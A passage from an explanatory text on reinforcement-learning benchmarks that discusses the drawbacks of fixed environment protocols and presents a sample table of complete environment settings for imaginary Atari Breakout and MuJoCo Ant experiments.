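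Keeping an environment fixed also preserves its faults, such as Walker2d's slippery foot. Patterson and colleagues nonetheless advise caution about changes, because older results lose their value as a reference and the change may favour certain algorithms. They say that Gym's limit in Mountain Car was meant to improve the performance of neural networks. Later comparisons of neural networks with older methods on this task therefore used a version that its designers had adjusted to help neural networks.

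The third drawback is that researchers tune their methods to the standard configuration. Tuning on some games and testing on others reduces this problem, but all the games still share one frame skip and one sticky-action probability. Castro found that even the choice of games can change whether DQN or Rainbow performs better. A sensible compromise is to use the standard settings for comparison with earlier work and repeat the main result under one or two others, such as a different time limit.

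All of these drawbacks come from requiring everyone to use the same settings. Reporting the settings takes a few lines of text, so the case for full reporting is much stronger than the case for any particular protocol.

### A model environment statement

The table gives a complete statement for two imaginary experiments. It combines the rules above with two measured checks and a reference run.

| Item | Atari experiment | MuJoCo experiment |
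|---|---|---|
| Task | ALE/Breakout-v5, default mode and difficulty | Ant-v5, standard robot file |
| Software | ale-py 0.11.1, Gymnasium 1.3.0; full package list and container digest with the code | MuJoCo 3.10.0 (not the MJX port), Gymnasium 1.3.0; full package list and container digest with the code |
| Observation | Maximum of the last two frames, grey, 84 by 84, four stacked | 105 numbers, including contact forces; no normalisation |
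| Actions | All 18 | Eight torques from −1 to 1 |
| Time per decision | Frame skip 4 in the wrapper, 1 in the environment | Five physics updates of 0.01 seconds |
| Randomness | Stickiness 25% at every frame; no random "do nothing" actions at the start | Start noise of scale 0.1 |
| Reward | Game points, clipped to between −1 and 1 in training only | Default weights: healthy 1, speed 1, control 0.5, contact 0.0005 |
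| Termination | Game over; lost lives have no effect | Torso height outside 0.2 to 1 metre |
| Truncation | 108,000 frames (27,000 decisions); the agent bootstraps | 1,000 steps (50 seconds); the agent bootstraps |
| Discount | 0.99 per decision in training, none in scores | 0.99 per step in training, none in scores |
| Training | 200 million frames (50 million decisions), ten runs | 1 million steps (13.9 simulated hours), ten runs |
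| Score | Mean of the last 100 training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, with all runs published | Mean of 100 test episodes after training, with all runs published |
| Measured check | 100 decisions advanced the emulator by 400 frames | Contact forces were non-zero when the ant stood on the ground |
| Reference run | DQN under the same settings, five runs | Stable-Baselines3's PPO under the same settings, five runs |

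The statement includes default values as well as changed ones, because a later release may change the defaults. If a reader reruns the reference algorithm on newer software and gets a clearly different score, they can also use the table to see which settings to check.
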